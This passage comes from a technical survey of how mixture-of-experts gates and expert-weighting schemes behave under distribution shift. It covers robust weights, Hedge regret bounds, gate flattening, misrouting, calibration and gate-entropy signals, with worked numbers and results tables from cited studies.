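RSE had the highest score in every column, but it beat the best expert by less than a point in three of them. The results don't show whether it sacrificed peak accuracy, because neither dataset has a test on unshifted data. The HuffPost shift was mild. All the combinations did better in 2018 than in 2016, so the headlines were not getting harder. On HuffPost, the DRO weights had lower overall and worst-year accuracy than ERM, perhaps because they protected against large changes in label frequencies that did not occur.

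Another test changed the inputs instead of the labels. The models had to find a letter hidden among 500 irrelevant tokens. Cetinkaya and colleagues chose the weights on sequences with the letter at the end and tested them on sequences with the letter in the middle. RSE scored 86.7%, the best expert 79.3% and equal weights 48.6%. But they had first replaced an expert that handled the middle position well, because it would have hidden the effect of combining. The result therefore applies to pools in which no expert handles the shift well alone.

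Cetinkaya and colleagues also extend the theory from classes to any fixed groups of data, such as source domains. The guarantee then covers new mixtures of known domains, as in the theory of Mansour and colleagues, but a mixture of experts with fixed weights still cannot use a different expert for each domain.

### Regret over time

All the objectives so far settle the weights before deployment. If the right answers become known as the system runs, it can adjust its weights as it goes. The natural measure is then regret over time. After T predictions, or rounds, it is

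regret = (total loss of the system) − (total loss of the best single expert in hindsight).

The standard algorithm is Hedge, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1997. It starts with equal weights. If Lₖ is the total loss of expert k so far, its weight in the next round is

gₖ = e^(−ηLₖ) / Σⱼ e^(−ηLⱼ).

This is a softmax over past performance and does not use the current input. The learning rate η determines how quickly weight moves away from experts that do badly. With η = 0.094, three experts with total losses of 20, 30 and 40 get weights of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10.

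de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, give a short proof of its guarantee for N experts with losses between 0 and 1. Let Z be the average of e^(−ηLₖ) over the experts after the last round. The best expert, with total loss L*, contributes e^(−ηL*)/N to this average, so −(1/η) ln Z is at most L* + (ln N)/η. Each round adds some amount to −(1/η) ln Z, and Hedge's loss in that round is at most η/8 larger than this amount. Adding up the rounds gives

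regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The best learning rate makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes √(T ln N / 2). With 3 experts and 1,000 rounds, Hedge's total loss is at most about 23 more than the best expert's, or 0.023 per round. If the loss is convex, the same bound holds for the weighted average of the experts' predictions.

According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), the guarantee assumes only that the losses are bounded, and no algorithm can improve on this rate of growth in the worst case. In the example with the peak and stable experts, Hedge's loss over 1,000 rounds is at most 0.119 per round if all the data are like the reference data and at most 0.239 if they all come from the shifted distribution. The better expert's loss is 0.10 in the first case and 0.22 in the second, so Hedge exceeds it by at most 0.019 without any advance information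 about which case applies. No fixed weights can match this in both cases if the experts' disagreement doesn't reduce the mixture's loss.

Hedge gives up a little accuracy when one expert is clearly the best. A simpler rule, follow-the-leader, gives all the weight to the expert with the lowest total loss so far. If each expert's losses are independent draws from an unchanging distribution and one expert has a lower average loss, the leader changes only a finite number of times, and the regret stops growing. Hedge with a learning rate set for the worst case typically keeps losing some accuracy because it still gives weight to worse experts. But de Rooij and colleagues give an example in which follow-the-leader does very badly. One expert has losses of ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the other has losses of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second round on, the leader always has a loss of 1. Over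 1,000 rounds, each expert's total loss is about 500, and follow-the-leader's is about 1,000. Hedge's regret would be at most 19.

Choosing weights by past performance can also beat every expert in practice. In *From Many Models, One*, Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2025) forecast quarterly US economic growth with groups of neural networks. Follow-the-leader and a version of Hedge that adjusts its own learning rate had substantially lower squared errors than individual networks and conventional averages. The theory guarantees only a loss close to the best expert's, not a lower one. The paper's bounds also assume that each expert's expected loss stays the same over time, which rules out shifts that change the experts' ranking.

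The ordinary Hedge bound still holds under such shifts, but it is less useful because it compares the system with one expert for the whole period. Suppose expert A loses 0.1 per round for 500 rounds and then 0.5 per round for another 500, while expert B does the reverse. Both have a total loss of 300. At the halfway point, Hedge has given B less than a millionth of the weight, and B needs nearly all the remaining rounds to catch up. Hedge's total loss is therefore also about 300, so its regret is close to zero, even though switching from A to B at the halfway point would have given a total loss of 100. To address this, Neuteboom (2022), in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment*, describes running several copies of Hedge that start at different rounds and using another algorithm to choose between them. Copies that started recently are less affected by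 old losses. With a suitable schedule, only ten copies are active at round 1,000.

All these algorithms need timely feedback on how well each expert did. A hospital, for example, may learn the right diagnosis only months later, or never. *ReForge* (2026) tested two routers that choose between algorithms for adjusting the quality of streamed video to network conditions. The algorithm RobustMPC was second worst on the network types used for training but best overall on four new datasets. The best algorithm also differed between the new datasets, and neither router kept up with these changes. *ReForge* concludes that a router must keep learning after deployment to do so.

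### Flattening a gate at test time

Even without feedback, a developer who suspects a shift can rely less on the gate by making its weights more even. The gate learned how to weight the experts from the old data, so evening out the weights limits the damage if what it learned no longer applies, much as the equal mix in the example limits the damage from the peak expert.

*Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (Honda, Oka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on shortcuts, the spurious correlations described earlier. In MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the number of shared words is a misleading clue. The test set HANS contains sentence pairs for which this clue fails. QQP and PAWS are a similar pair of datasets for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. FEVER, a dataset for checking claims, has a version without its usual shortcuts, called FEVER Symmetric.

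Honda and colleagues added 10 or 15 small experts and a gate to the final layer of BERT, a 2018 language model. During training, a penalty encouraged the gate to send different inputs to different experts. On HANS and PAWS, one or a few experts received most of the weight. After training, Honda and colleagues replaced the gate's weights with either equal weights or a pessimistic rule. The pessimistic rule scores each possible answer by the lowest probability any expert gives it, then chooses the answer with the highest score. Honda and colleagues prove that this rule minimises the worst-case error when the right gate weights could be anything. The table shows accuracy averaged over five training runs.

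| Weights | MNLI | HANS (shifted) | QQP | PAWS (shifted) | FEVER | FEVER Symmetric (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gate | 84.4 | 59.4 | 91.4 | 34.9 | 87.0 | 58.9 |
| Equal weights | 83.0 | 63.6 | 89.1 | 47.0 | 87.6 | 62.2 |
| Pessimistic rule | 81.0 | 67.2 | 83.8 | 55.7 | 85.3 | 61.8 |

On QQP, the pessimistic rule lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on familiar data and raised it by 20.8 on shifted data. This shrank the gap between the two test sets from 56.5 points to 28.1, though accuracy on the shifted data was still only 55.7%, a little better than random guessing. On the familiar data, the standard deviation across training runs rose from 0.1 points with the learned gate to 7.3 with the pessimistic rule. A flatter gate can therefore make accuracy steadier across test sets but less predictable across training runs.

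When there are only two possible answers, the pessimistic rule always follows the most confident expert, because the lowest probability any expert gives one answer is one minus the highest probability any expert gives the other. The rule is therefore less cautious than it sounds, and its success on PAWS depended on the most confident expert being right more often than the expert the gate preferred.

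Equal weights are a good hedge only if the experts are about equally good and rely on different clues. When Honda and colleagues trained the system without the penalty, equal weights reached only 60.0% on HANS. When they replaced BERT with a larger model, equal weights lowered accuracy on HANS from 66.3% to 60.8%, while the pessimistic rule raised it to 74.4%. Cetinkaya and colleagues tested experts of very unequal quality and found that equal weights did much worse than ERM on the hardest class in TREC.

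Honda and colleagues suggest flattening the gate only when the data seem to have shifted. Their training penalty, which measures how similar the gate's weights are across inputs, can be computed without labels. It rose from 0.017 on MNLI to 0.633 on HANS, a difference that is easy to detect. On FEVER, however, it fell after the shift, and by much less, so it would be hard to choose a threshold in advance.

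A developer can also partly flatten a gate's weights by dividing its scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. In the tumour-slide example, a temperature of 2 changes the weights from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Higher temperatures bring the weights closer to equal, but averaging more evenly can make the combined probabilities too cautious on familiar data.

Later methods learn the temperature. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) trains a small network to predict a temperature for each input. The training loss penalizes low temperatures, so the gate becomes sharp only where this improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. *Variational Routing* (2026) uses the same method inside language models. Because the network learns from the training data, it may still choose a low temperature for an unfamiliar input that resembles a familiar one.

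Another option is to leave the gate sharp and reduce the damage when it chooses badly. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, apply the worst-case objective to the experts. During training, their method estimates how much each expert in a layer contributes to the loss and gives more weight to those with the highest loss. In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, this raised the average score on seven language tasks from 66.3% to 67.7%. The experts' losses became more even, with almost no change in their mean. When Teng and colleagues forced the model to use lower-ranked experts, the extra loss was 4.3% smaller than with ordinary training. This gain in robustness is modest, but scores on ordinary tasks also improved, so there was no sign of the lost accuracy that robust weights often bring.

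## What happens when the gate misjudges unfamiliar inputs

Developers add a gate because no single expert works well on all the new data. But the gate is also a learned model, usually trained on the same old data as the experts, and it is subject to the same shift. The case for gating therefore depends on a questionable assumption, that the gate can still identify the more accurate experts on inputs where the experts themselves have become unreliable.

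### How often the gate must be right

In the earlier table of three experts and three test sets, the right expert for a test set scores 90 on average, and the wrong ones score 67.7. Suppose the gate sends a share q of the inputs to the right expert, and its mistakes are unrelated to how hard an input is. Its mean score is then

90q + 67.7(1 − q) = 67.7 + 22.3q.

Expert C, the best fixed expert, has a mean of 77. The gate matches it when q = (77 − 67.7) / 22.3, or about 42%. Below that, the developer would do better to remove the gate and use C alone. A gate that is right 38% of the time has learned something about the inputs, since random choice among three experts is right 33% of the time, but it still does worse than C.

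In general, a gate breaks even with a fixed alternative when it picks the right expert a fraction (F − W) / (R − W) of the time, where F is the mean score of the alternative, R that of the right expert and W that of the wrong ones. To match expert A, which has a mean of 74.0, the gate needs to be right only 28% of the time, which is less than chance. A gate choosing among the three specialists would have to be right 78% of the time to match a generalist that scored 85 on every test set.

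A gate can also do worse than chance, because a clue that helped it on the old data may mislead it on the new data. In the tests by Honda and colleagues described earlier, the learned gate scored 12 points lower on PAWS than equal weights did.

### Stronger specialists raise the stakes

The next table compares three invented pools of three experts. Each expert has one home test set, and the experts in a pool are equally good overall. The best fixed expert has a mean of 76 in every pool.

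| Expert's score at home / elsewhere | Gate right 90% of the time | Right 50% | Right 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 74 | 79.4 | 77.0 | 75.2 |
| 90 / 69 | 87.9 | 79.5 | 73.2 |
| 98 / 65 | 94.7 | 81.5 | 71.6 |

All three pools break even at 33% routing accuracy, but each routing decision matters more when the experts are more specialised. If a shift lowers routing accuracy from 90% to 50%, the mixture of mild specialists loses 2.4 points and the mixture of strong specialists loses 13.2. The mixture of strong specialists is therefore much less steady. It is still ahead at 50% accuracy, but at 20% it is the worst choice.

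Gating offers no gain when the experts are not specialised. Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, combined networks that label every pixel of a street scene. In one experiment, the experts were trained on the same images and differed only in their starting weights. Mixtures of 2, 5 and 10 experts scored 0.628, 0.627 and 0.635 on a measure of overlap with the true labels. A single network scored about 0.640, as did plain averaging with any number of experts.

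### How a gate goes wrong

A gate may misroute an unfamiliar input that superficially resembles what an expert usually receives. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) describes how this could happen in layer-level mixtures inside language models. The gate compares an input's internal representation with those each expert usually receives. These representations tend to lie close together even when the inputs differ in meaning, so a text full of technical vocabulary on another subject might go to experts that specialise in computer science. Those experts then produce a fluent, confident continuation, so nothing in the output shows the routing error. The paper argues this conceptually and does not measure it.

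The softmax function keeps only the differences between the gate's scores, so scores of 6, 5 and 4 give exactly the same weights as −4, −5 and −6. An input that suits no expert can therefore get the same confident weights as an input that suits one of them very well.

A gate can also fail on familiar inputs if the experts' reliability has changed. *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this in a small regression problem with four experts, two of which swapped noise levels partway through training. A standard gate, which scores experts from the input alone, ended with a loss of 0.154. A gate that also multiplied each score by a running estimate of that expert's recent accuracy ended at 0.073, and its estimates reflected the swap within 20 steps. Like Hedge, this second gate requires the correct answers while it is running.

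### Hard and soft routing when the gate is wrong

Soft routing limits the damage from a mistake only if the gate is unsure. In the opening tumour-slide example, the favoured expert was wrong, and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 cut the loss from 2.30 to 1.24. Weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would have cut it only to 2.20.

Rastegar (2026), in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models*, makes this precise. Let Δ be the gap between the two highest scores for an input, τ the temperature and K the number of experts. The total weight on all experts except the favourite is at most

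(K − 1) × e^(−Δ/τ).

With three experts, a temperature of 1 and a gap of 5, the other two experts share at most 1.3% of the weight. Soft and hard routing can therefore differ noticeably only on inputs where the gate is nearly tied. Rastegar proves that, for squared error, the share of such inputs controls the difference between the two rules' average losses as the temperature falls.

That share depends on the data as well as the gate, so a shift can change it. If the new inputs fall near ties, soft routing will behave very differently from hard routing, and often more safely. If they fall deep inside the wrong expert's region, both will fail. Rastegar's theorems do not determine which case a given shift will produce.

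### Calibrated experts do not guarantee a calibrated mixture

Hard routing has its own advantage when the experts' confidence is reliable. In *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift*, Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026) assume that every expert is calibrated on the inputs the gate sends it, and ask whether the whole system stays calibrated after a shift.

With hard routing, the system's confidence on an input is the chosen expert's confidence. Suppose a history expert and a mathematics expert are each right 80% of the time when they report 80% confidence. If the test data contain more mathematics than the training data, answers with 80% confidence are still right 80% of the time. Wong and colleagues prove that the system stays calibrated under any shift that leaves each expert's accuracy at each confidence level unchanged, such as a shift that changes only how often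 inputs fall into each expert's region.

With soft routing, the same final confidence can come from different expert predictions. Two equally weighted experts might put the probability of a tumour at 0.9 and 0.5, or they might both put it at 0.7, and the mixture predicts 0.7 either way. Suppose the slide contains a tumour 90% of the time in the first situation and 50% of the time in the second. If the situations are equally common, 70% of these slides contain a tumour, and the mixture is calibrated. If a shift makes the first situation 20% of cases and the second 80%, only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58% of the slides contain a tumour. If the shares are 80% and 20% instead, 82% do.

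No input, label or expert changed in this example. Calibrating the experts does not prevent the problem, because each expert's errors here can be offset by its errors on other inputs where it reports the same confidence. Wong and colleagues prove that a soft mixture stays calibrated under every such change in proportions only if its predictions are already right on average within each situation.

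The calibration guarantee for hard routing does not cover a new domain where an expert's confidence no longer matches its accuracy. It can even fail for a new mixture of known domains if one expert's region contains inputs from two hospitals and the expert is overconfident at one and underconfident at the other. A hard gate can also be perfectly calibrated and still make more mistakes if it sends more inputs to an unsure expert.

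### Training the mixture on its hardest examples

To make soft mixtures more reliable, Wong and colleagues give more weight to training examples with a high loss. In each batch, an example with loss L gets a weight proportional to e^(ηL), where η sets how strongly the loss affects the weight. With η = 1, an example with a loss of 2.1 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a loss of 0.1. A variant called Robust Filtered keeps the ordinary training loss and adds weight only for examples where the gate seems to matter, either because the mixture does worse than its best expert or because the experts disagree strongly.

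The tests used a soft gate and four experts, each a small classifier on top of one shared network, so the experts were much less independent than separately trained models. The table shows accuracy and then calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, both in percentage points. People often disagreed on how to label the photographs. The comments come from CivilComments and mention demographic groups. For each of the last two columns, the models were trained on three styles of picture other than the one tested.

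| System | Ambiguous photographs | Comments | Art paintings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 64.8 / 27.6 | 86.7 / 10.5 | 78.0 / 12.8 | 63.7 / 21.7 |
| Ordinary mixture | 63.7 / 28.1 | 86.6 / 10.8 | 76.7 / 14.1 | 66.7 / 18.3 |
| Mixture with separately calibrated experts | 63.7 / 26.2 | 86.6 / 10.1 | 76.7 / 11.9 | 66.7 / 19.0 |
| Robust MoE | 61.2 / 7.4 | 86.8 / 3.7 | 69.2 / 8.8 | 66.6 / 3.3 |
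| Robust Filtered | 62.4 / 12.2 | 86.9 / 4.0 | 73.2 / 7.5 | 67.0 / 6.5 |

Calibrating the experts one by one barely helped, as the theory predicts, but both robust versions greatly reduced the calibration error. They lost no accuracy on comments and sketches, but on art paintings Robust MoE was 7.5 points less accurate than the ordinary mixture and Robust Filtered was 3.5 points less accurate. On the full set of photographs, Robust MoE had a calibration error of 9.0 points, compared with 5.5 for the ordinary mixture and 1.3 for Robust Filtered. This makes Robust Filtered the safer choice if the size of the shift is unknown.

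The experiments are weaker evidence about the cause of the problem. The single network, which has no gate, was about as badly calibrated as the ordinary mixture, so most of the error probably came from the usual overconfidence of neural networks on hard inputs. Wong and colleagues didn't train a single network with their robust objective, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from routing. They also didn't test a hard gate.

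### Experts that cope with the wrong inputs

A developer can also accept that the gate will make mistakes and try to make them less harmful, as the robust training method of Teng and colleagues, described earlier, aims to do. To test the method, they replaced the experts the gate ranked highest for each token with ones from the middle of its ranking.

| Training method | Loss with normal routing | Loss with forced misrouting |
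|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.187 | 7.249 |
| Robust | 3.182 | 7.071 |

The 4.3% reduction in extra loss mentioned earlier comes from this test. Misrouting still increased the loss enormously. A loss of 3.18 corresponds to a typical probability of about 4% for the correct token, while both losses after misrouting correspond to less than 0.1%. The test is harsh, since a real shift may only swap an expert for one ranked slightly lower, but it suggests that robust training cannot replace a good gate.

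Teng and colleagues also measured the loss on 60,000 examples from six families of benchmarks that the models had not trained on. The average loss was almost the same with the robust method (3.157 against 3.151), while the gap between the best and worst experts was 7% narrower. So the experts became more even on unfamiliar data, but the model as a whole did not become more accurate. The experts did not become generalists either, since each one's advantage on its preferred kind of text grew by 30%. These results concern layer-level experts.

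### Using more experts when the gate is unsure

Most layer-level mixtures use the same number of experts for every token. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (Saliencro, Desai and colleagues, 2026) introduces Confidence-Adaptive Routing of Experts (CARE), which varies the number. CARE adds experts in descending order of weight until their combined weight reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, it uses one expert if the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and two if they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the chosen experts' outputs differ a lot, CARE adds up to two more. The developer sets the threshold so that the average number of experts matches a budget.

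The experts were 16 small trainable additions to layers of a frozen language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With an average of four experts per token, CARE compared with other methods as follows:

- On eight tests of common sense, it scored 86.5%, compared with 86.0% for the best method that always used four experts.
- On harder and more ambiguous questions from the same subjects as the ordinary tests, it scored 53.1%, while always using four experts gave 50.3%.
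- It matched the accuracy of four fixed experts with an average of 3.5, a saving of 12%.

Choosing the number of experts at random lowered accuracy slightly, so the gate's weights carried useful information. The extra rule about disagreement made no difference to accuracy. However, the shifted test suited CARE, because ambiguous questions made the gate's weights more even, and CARE uses more experts when the weights are even. If a shift makes a gate confidently wrong, CARE will use fewer experts on the inputs that need more. Saliencro and colleagues acknowledge that a badly trained gate weakens the method.

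Adding experts does not always help when the gate is unsure. Saliencro, Desai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Is Not Enough* that the remaining experts may be just as unsure. Suppose two experts estimate the probability of a tumour at 0.95 and 0.05 on one slide, and both estimate it at 0.5 on another. With equal weights, the mixture's estimate is 0.5 for both slides, so its total uncertainty is the same. On the first slide the experts disagree, and a third might resolve the disagreement. On the second, both find the evidence ambiguous, and another similar expert would probably only add computation.

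One proposal is to predict how much the next expert would reduce the loss, add that expert only if the reduction justifies the extra computation, and decline to answer if the remaining risk is too high. The guarantee for these predictions assumes that new data resemble the calibration data, so it can fail under distribution shift.

Another possibility is to average the weights that several gates assign to the experts. Veselý and Jitaru show that the error decomposition for experts also holds for gates combined this way. On every input, familiar or not, the averaged gate's squared error is therefore never higher than the average squared error of the separate gates. The averaged gate can still do worse than the best fixed expert, particularly if all the gates learned the same misleading clue.

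### Gate entropy as a warning sign

If the gate's uncertainty indicated that an input was unfamiliar, a system could use that signal to flatten the gate's weights, call on more experts or ask a person. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the entropy of the weights, −Σₖ gₖ log gₖ, which is zero when one expert has all the weight and highest when the weights are equal.

The evidence suggests that gate entropy is a weak signal of unfamiliar input. Besides the street-scene experiment described above, Pavlitska and colleagues tested a mixture of two complete networks, one trained on urban roads and one on highways. Its gate entropy was almost the same on familiar scenes as on ambiguous scenes of a kind missing from the training data. The uncertainty of the mixture's final predictions was more useful, and on the ambiguous scenes it was better calibrated than an ensemble's on all but one of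 their measures.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) used a closely related signal, the largest gate weight, in models with five small experts on one shared network. The models were trained on CIFAR-10 and then tested on distinguishing its images from house numbers, objects of other classes and random noise. The table shows AUROC, the measure used earlier for detectors of faked images, where 0.5 is chance.

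| Signal | House numbers | Other objects | Random noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gate weight | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Confidence of an ordinary network | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Disagreement in a deep ensemble | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The gate's entropy was a poor alarm even on pure noise, which should be easy to detect. This is probably because the gate learns which expert to prefer, and nothing in its training rewards it for spreading its weight across experts on inputs unlike the training data. Entropy can also be high on a familiar input when two experts handle it equally well.

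The gate's scores before the softmax may be more informative than the probabilities after it. For a layer-level language model, *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* reports an AUROC of 0.679 for the entropy of expert selection and 0.786 for the variance of the gate's scores over repeated randomised passes. Randomising the gate hardly helped without using this variance, since the entropy of the randomised gate scored only 0.684.

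*Variational Routing* builds such uncertainty into the gate. It tests the learned temperature described earlier and a second version, in which a small network predicts a range of plausible scores for each token, including how the experts' scores vary together. The system draws several sets of scores from this range and averages the resulting weights. Across the fine-tuned language models tested, the two versions made routing up to 38% more stable under random input noise and raised AUROC for unfamiliar inputs by up to 12%, with less than 1% extra computation. They also cut calibration error by up to 94%, though this was measured on familiar data. These results are also for layer-level experts.

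### When extra experts add instability

Using more experts does not always make a system better or steadier. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) studied emotion recognition with a gate that gave most of the weight to one or two experts. Changing the gate's input raised the entropy-based effective number of experts from 1.88 to 3.25 on a held-out recording session, but neither accuracy nor its variation between training runs changed significantly.

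In *More Experts, Worse Dynamics* (Pandey, 2026), a model with four experts performed less consistently across training runs than a model with one. Both were state-space models, which predict a sequence by repeatedly multiplying a hidden state by a transition operator. The artificial data switched between chaotic, oscillating and noisy stretches, which seems ideal for specialists. Over five training runs, the mean error was 0.0258 with one expert and 0.0283 with four. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.53), and the four-expert model won two of the five runs. The difference in consistency was clearer, as the standard deviation of the error was about ten times as large with four experts (0.0069) as with one (0.0007).

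This instability is between training runs on the same kind of data, not between test sets. Still, a developer who trains a system once cannot know whether that run was a good one.

The gate normally sent nearly every time step to one expert, so Pandey trained another version with the correct type of data as a label throughout. Its error fell by 65% on the chaotic stretches but rose by 65% on the oscillating stretches and 17% on the noisy ones, and the overall error was higher than with one expert. Even with the labels, the gate used only two experts for the three types of data, so this did not test perfect specialisation.

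Part of the explanation is specific to this design, which averaged the experts' transition operators instead of their predictions. Suppose two operators each rotate the hidden state and shrink it by 5% per step, with rotations that differ by 90 degrees. Their equal average shrinks the state by about 33% per step. After ten steps, each expert alone would keep 60% of the original signal, while the average would keep about 2%. Averaging the operators therefore damps the oscillations that the experts learned to model. In a comparison of four-expert models, averaging the predictions gave an error of 0.071 and averaging the operators gave 0.084, but a single expert did better than both.

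## Tests of gated experts in vision and reinforcement learning

A test of a gated system is easiest to interpret when it scores the mixture, each expert and a plain average of the experts' outputs on the same shifted data. If the mixture beats its experts but not the average, the gain came from combining the experts, and the gate added nothing. Few studies report all three scores, and in several that do, the plain average is hard to beat.

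### Three experts for common and rare classes

Most large photograph collections are long-tailed, so a few classes have many images and most have few. A classifier trained on such a collection leans towards the common classes. Zhang, Hooi and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition*, give the example of a car whose vision system learned in a city, where pedestrians are common and stones on the road are rare. In the mountains the label frequencies shift, and stones become common and pedestrians rare.

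Their system, SADE, has three experts that learn from the same images and share most of one network, but each has its own final layers and loss. Suppose there are 100 pedestrians in the training data for every stone. The frequent-class expert uses ordinary cross-entropy, so its scores favour pedestrians. For the balanced expert, the loss adds log 100, or 4.6, to the pedestrian score's lead over the stone score during training, so the network doesn't have to learn that lead, and in use it scores images as if the two classes were equally common. For the rare-class expert, the simplest version of the loss adds twice as much, 9.2, and the network compensates by learning scores that favour stones.

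The table shows accuracy on a long-tailed version of ImageNet, measured on the same number of test images for each class. Frequent classes have more than 100 training images, and rare ones have fewer than 20.

| System | Frequent classes | Medium classes | Rare classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent-class expert | 68.8 | 43.7 | 17.2 | 49.8 |
| Balanced expert | 65.5 | 50.5 | 33.3 | 53.9 |
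| Rare-class expert | 43.4 | 48.6 | 53.9 | 47.3 |
| Equal weights | 67.0 | 56.7 | 42.6 | 58.8 |

The equal-weight combination was 1.8 points behind one specialist on frequent classes and 11.3 points behind another on rare classes, but overall it was 4.9 points ahead of the best expert. The pattern was the same on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, where equal weights scored 49.4% and the best expert 44.2%.

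The experts' specialisation contributed to these gains, which involved no gate. RIDE, an earlier system, also combines three experts, but its training pushes their predictions apart without giving them different specialities. Its experts scored between 52.5% and 52.8% individually and 56.3% together. SADE's experts scored 2.3 points lower than RIDE's on average, but 2.5 points higher when combined.

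### Weighting experts by the stability of their predictions

SADE can also adjust its weights to a new test set without labels. It makes two randomly altered copies of each test image and sets the three weights to maximize the agreement between its predictions for the two copies, measured as the dot product of the two probability vectors, averaged over the images. This works because each expert's predictions are more stable on the classes it specializes in. The similarity between the frequent-class expert's predictions for two copies was 0.60 on frequent classes and 0.43 on rare ones. For the rare-class expert, it was 0.52 on frequent classes and 0.58 on rare ones.

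The agreement score is also higher for confident predictions. Two identical predictions score 0.82 if each gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.5 if each gives them 0.5 and 0.5. Giving the same confident wrong answer to both copies would therefore score high. SADE limits this risk by adjusting only three numbers and keeping the experts frozen.

Zhang and colleagues built test sets in which the most common class had up to 50 times as many images as the rarest, with classes ranked by frequency either as in training or in reverse. At the 50-fold imbalance, the weights on the frequent-class, balanced and rare-class experts were 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13 in the training order and 0.17, 0.27 and 0.56 in the reverse order. The system fits one set of weights for each test set and applies it to every image, so the weighting is not a gate in the strict sense. Fitting the weights requires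 a batch of images from the new distribution.

| System | Same order, 50:1 | Same order, 10:1 | Even | Reversed, 10:1 | Reversed, 50:1 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary loss | 66.1 | 60.3 | 48.0 | 34.9 | 27.6 | 38.5 |
| One network, balanced loss | 63.2 | 59.5 | 52.3 | 45.0 | 40.8 | 22.4 |
| RIDE | 67.6 | 64.0 | 56.3 | 48.7 | 44.0 | 23.6 |
| SADE, equal weights | 65.5 | 63.6 | 58.8 | 53.1 | 49.8 | 15.7 |
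| SADE, adjusted weights | 69.4 | 65.4 | 58.8 | 54.5 | 53.1 | 16.3 |

Most of the steadiness comes from having three different experts, since weighting them equally already cut the spread to 15.7 points. Adjusting the weights raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points at both extremes and left the spread about the same. Adjustment changed nothing on the even test set because the adjusted weights were almost equal.

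Adjusting a model to unlabelled data can also make it worse. Zhang and colleagues tried three other methods on the same experts: training on the system's own guesses, making its predictions more confident, and estimating the new class frequencies. On the most strongly reversed test set, these scored 42.4%, 45.7% and 36.8%, while equal weights with no adjustment scored 49.8%.

The hardest comparison is with each specialist on the classes it handles best. When the test images came only from frequent classes, the adjusted system scored 71.0%, while the best expert on those classes had scored 68.8% on them in the even test. The corresponding scores were 57.2% and 50.5% for medium classes, and 53.6% and 53.9% for rare classes. The system's 0.3-point deficit on rare classes is small enough to come from slight differences between the test sets.

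### Combining experts with labels from every domain

Where labels are available, a developer can train the combiner on them. Wang, Polo and colleagues (2024) call this the Fusion of Experts in *Fusing Models with Complementary Expertise*. They assume one expert per domain, some labelled data from every domain, and test data that mix all the domains. For classification, a small network takes the experts' output probabilities and predicts the class. For language models, the network takes one average per expert, computed over that expert's internal representations of the question and its own answer. The network then picks an expert, and the system returns that expert's answer.

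The method addresses weaknesses in two simpler rules. Averaging can dilute the output of the one expert that has the right answer, as when specialists in geometry, natural science and history all answer a question about Pythagoras' theorem. Choosing the most confident expert fails when that expert is confident about data unlike its training data. Wang and colleagues report large improvements over the individual experts on images, summaries and question answering.

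Beating single experts is easy in this setting. With ten equally common domains, an expert that is 95% accurate on its own domain and 40% accurate on the others has an overall accuracy of only 45.5%. Comparing the trained combiner with the averaging and confidence rules is a better test of whether it is worth having.

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect that the experts' outputs are enough for choosing between them. It rests on Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. For K experts,

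P(wrong expert) ≥ (H − I − log 2) / log(K − 1).

H is the uncertainty about which expert is best for an input, and I is the information that the experts' outputs carry about it. With ten experts equally likely to be best, H is 2.30. If the outputs carry no information, the combiner must choose wrongly at least 73% of the time. This lower bound falls to zero once I reaches 1.61. The inequality can therefore identify cases in which choosing must fail, but it can't show that a particular combiner will succeed, especially on a domain where the combiner has no labels.

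A variant called FrugalFoE aims to run fewer experts by running them one at a time. After each one, it finds validation examples on which the experts run so far gave outputs similar to those for the current input. It uses these examples to estimate whether another expert would reduce the expected loss by more than the penalty for running it. The estimates need similar examples, which may be missing after a shift.

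In *Calibrated Ensembles Can Mitigate Accuracy Tradeoffs under Distribution Shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) combined a standard model, which did better on familiar data, with a robust model, which did better after a shift. They calibrated each model on familiar data and then averaged the two models' predictions. On eleven datasets with natural shifts, the ensemble had strong accuracy both before and after the shift.

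If the robust model gives the right one of two classes a probability of 0.7 after a shift and an overconfident standard model gives it 0.2, the average is 0.45 and the combined prediction is wrong. If calibration makes the standard model less confident, so that it gives the right class 0.35, the average is 0.525 and the prediction is right. Confidence here acts partly as a gate, since the less certain model moves the average less. The analysis also requires that no misleading clue reverses its meaning after the shift, because a standard model relying on such a clue would be confidently wrong.

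### Frozen detectors of faked images

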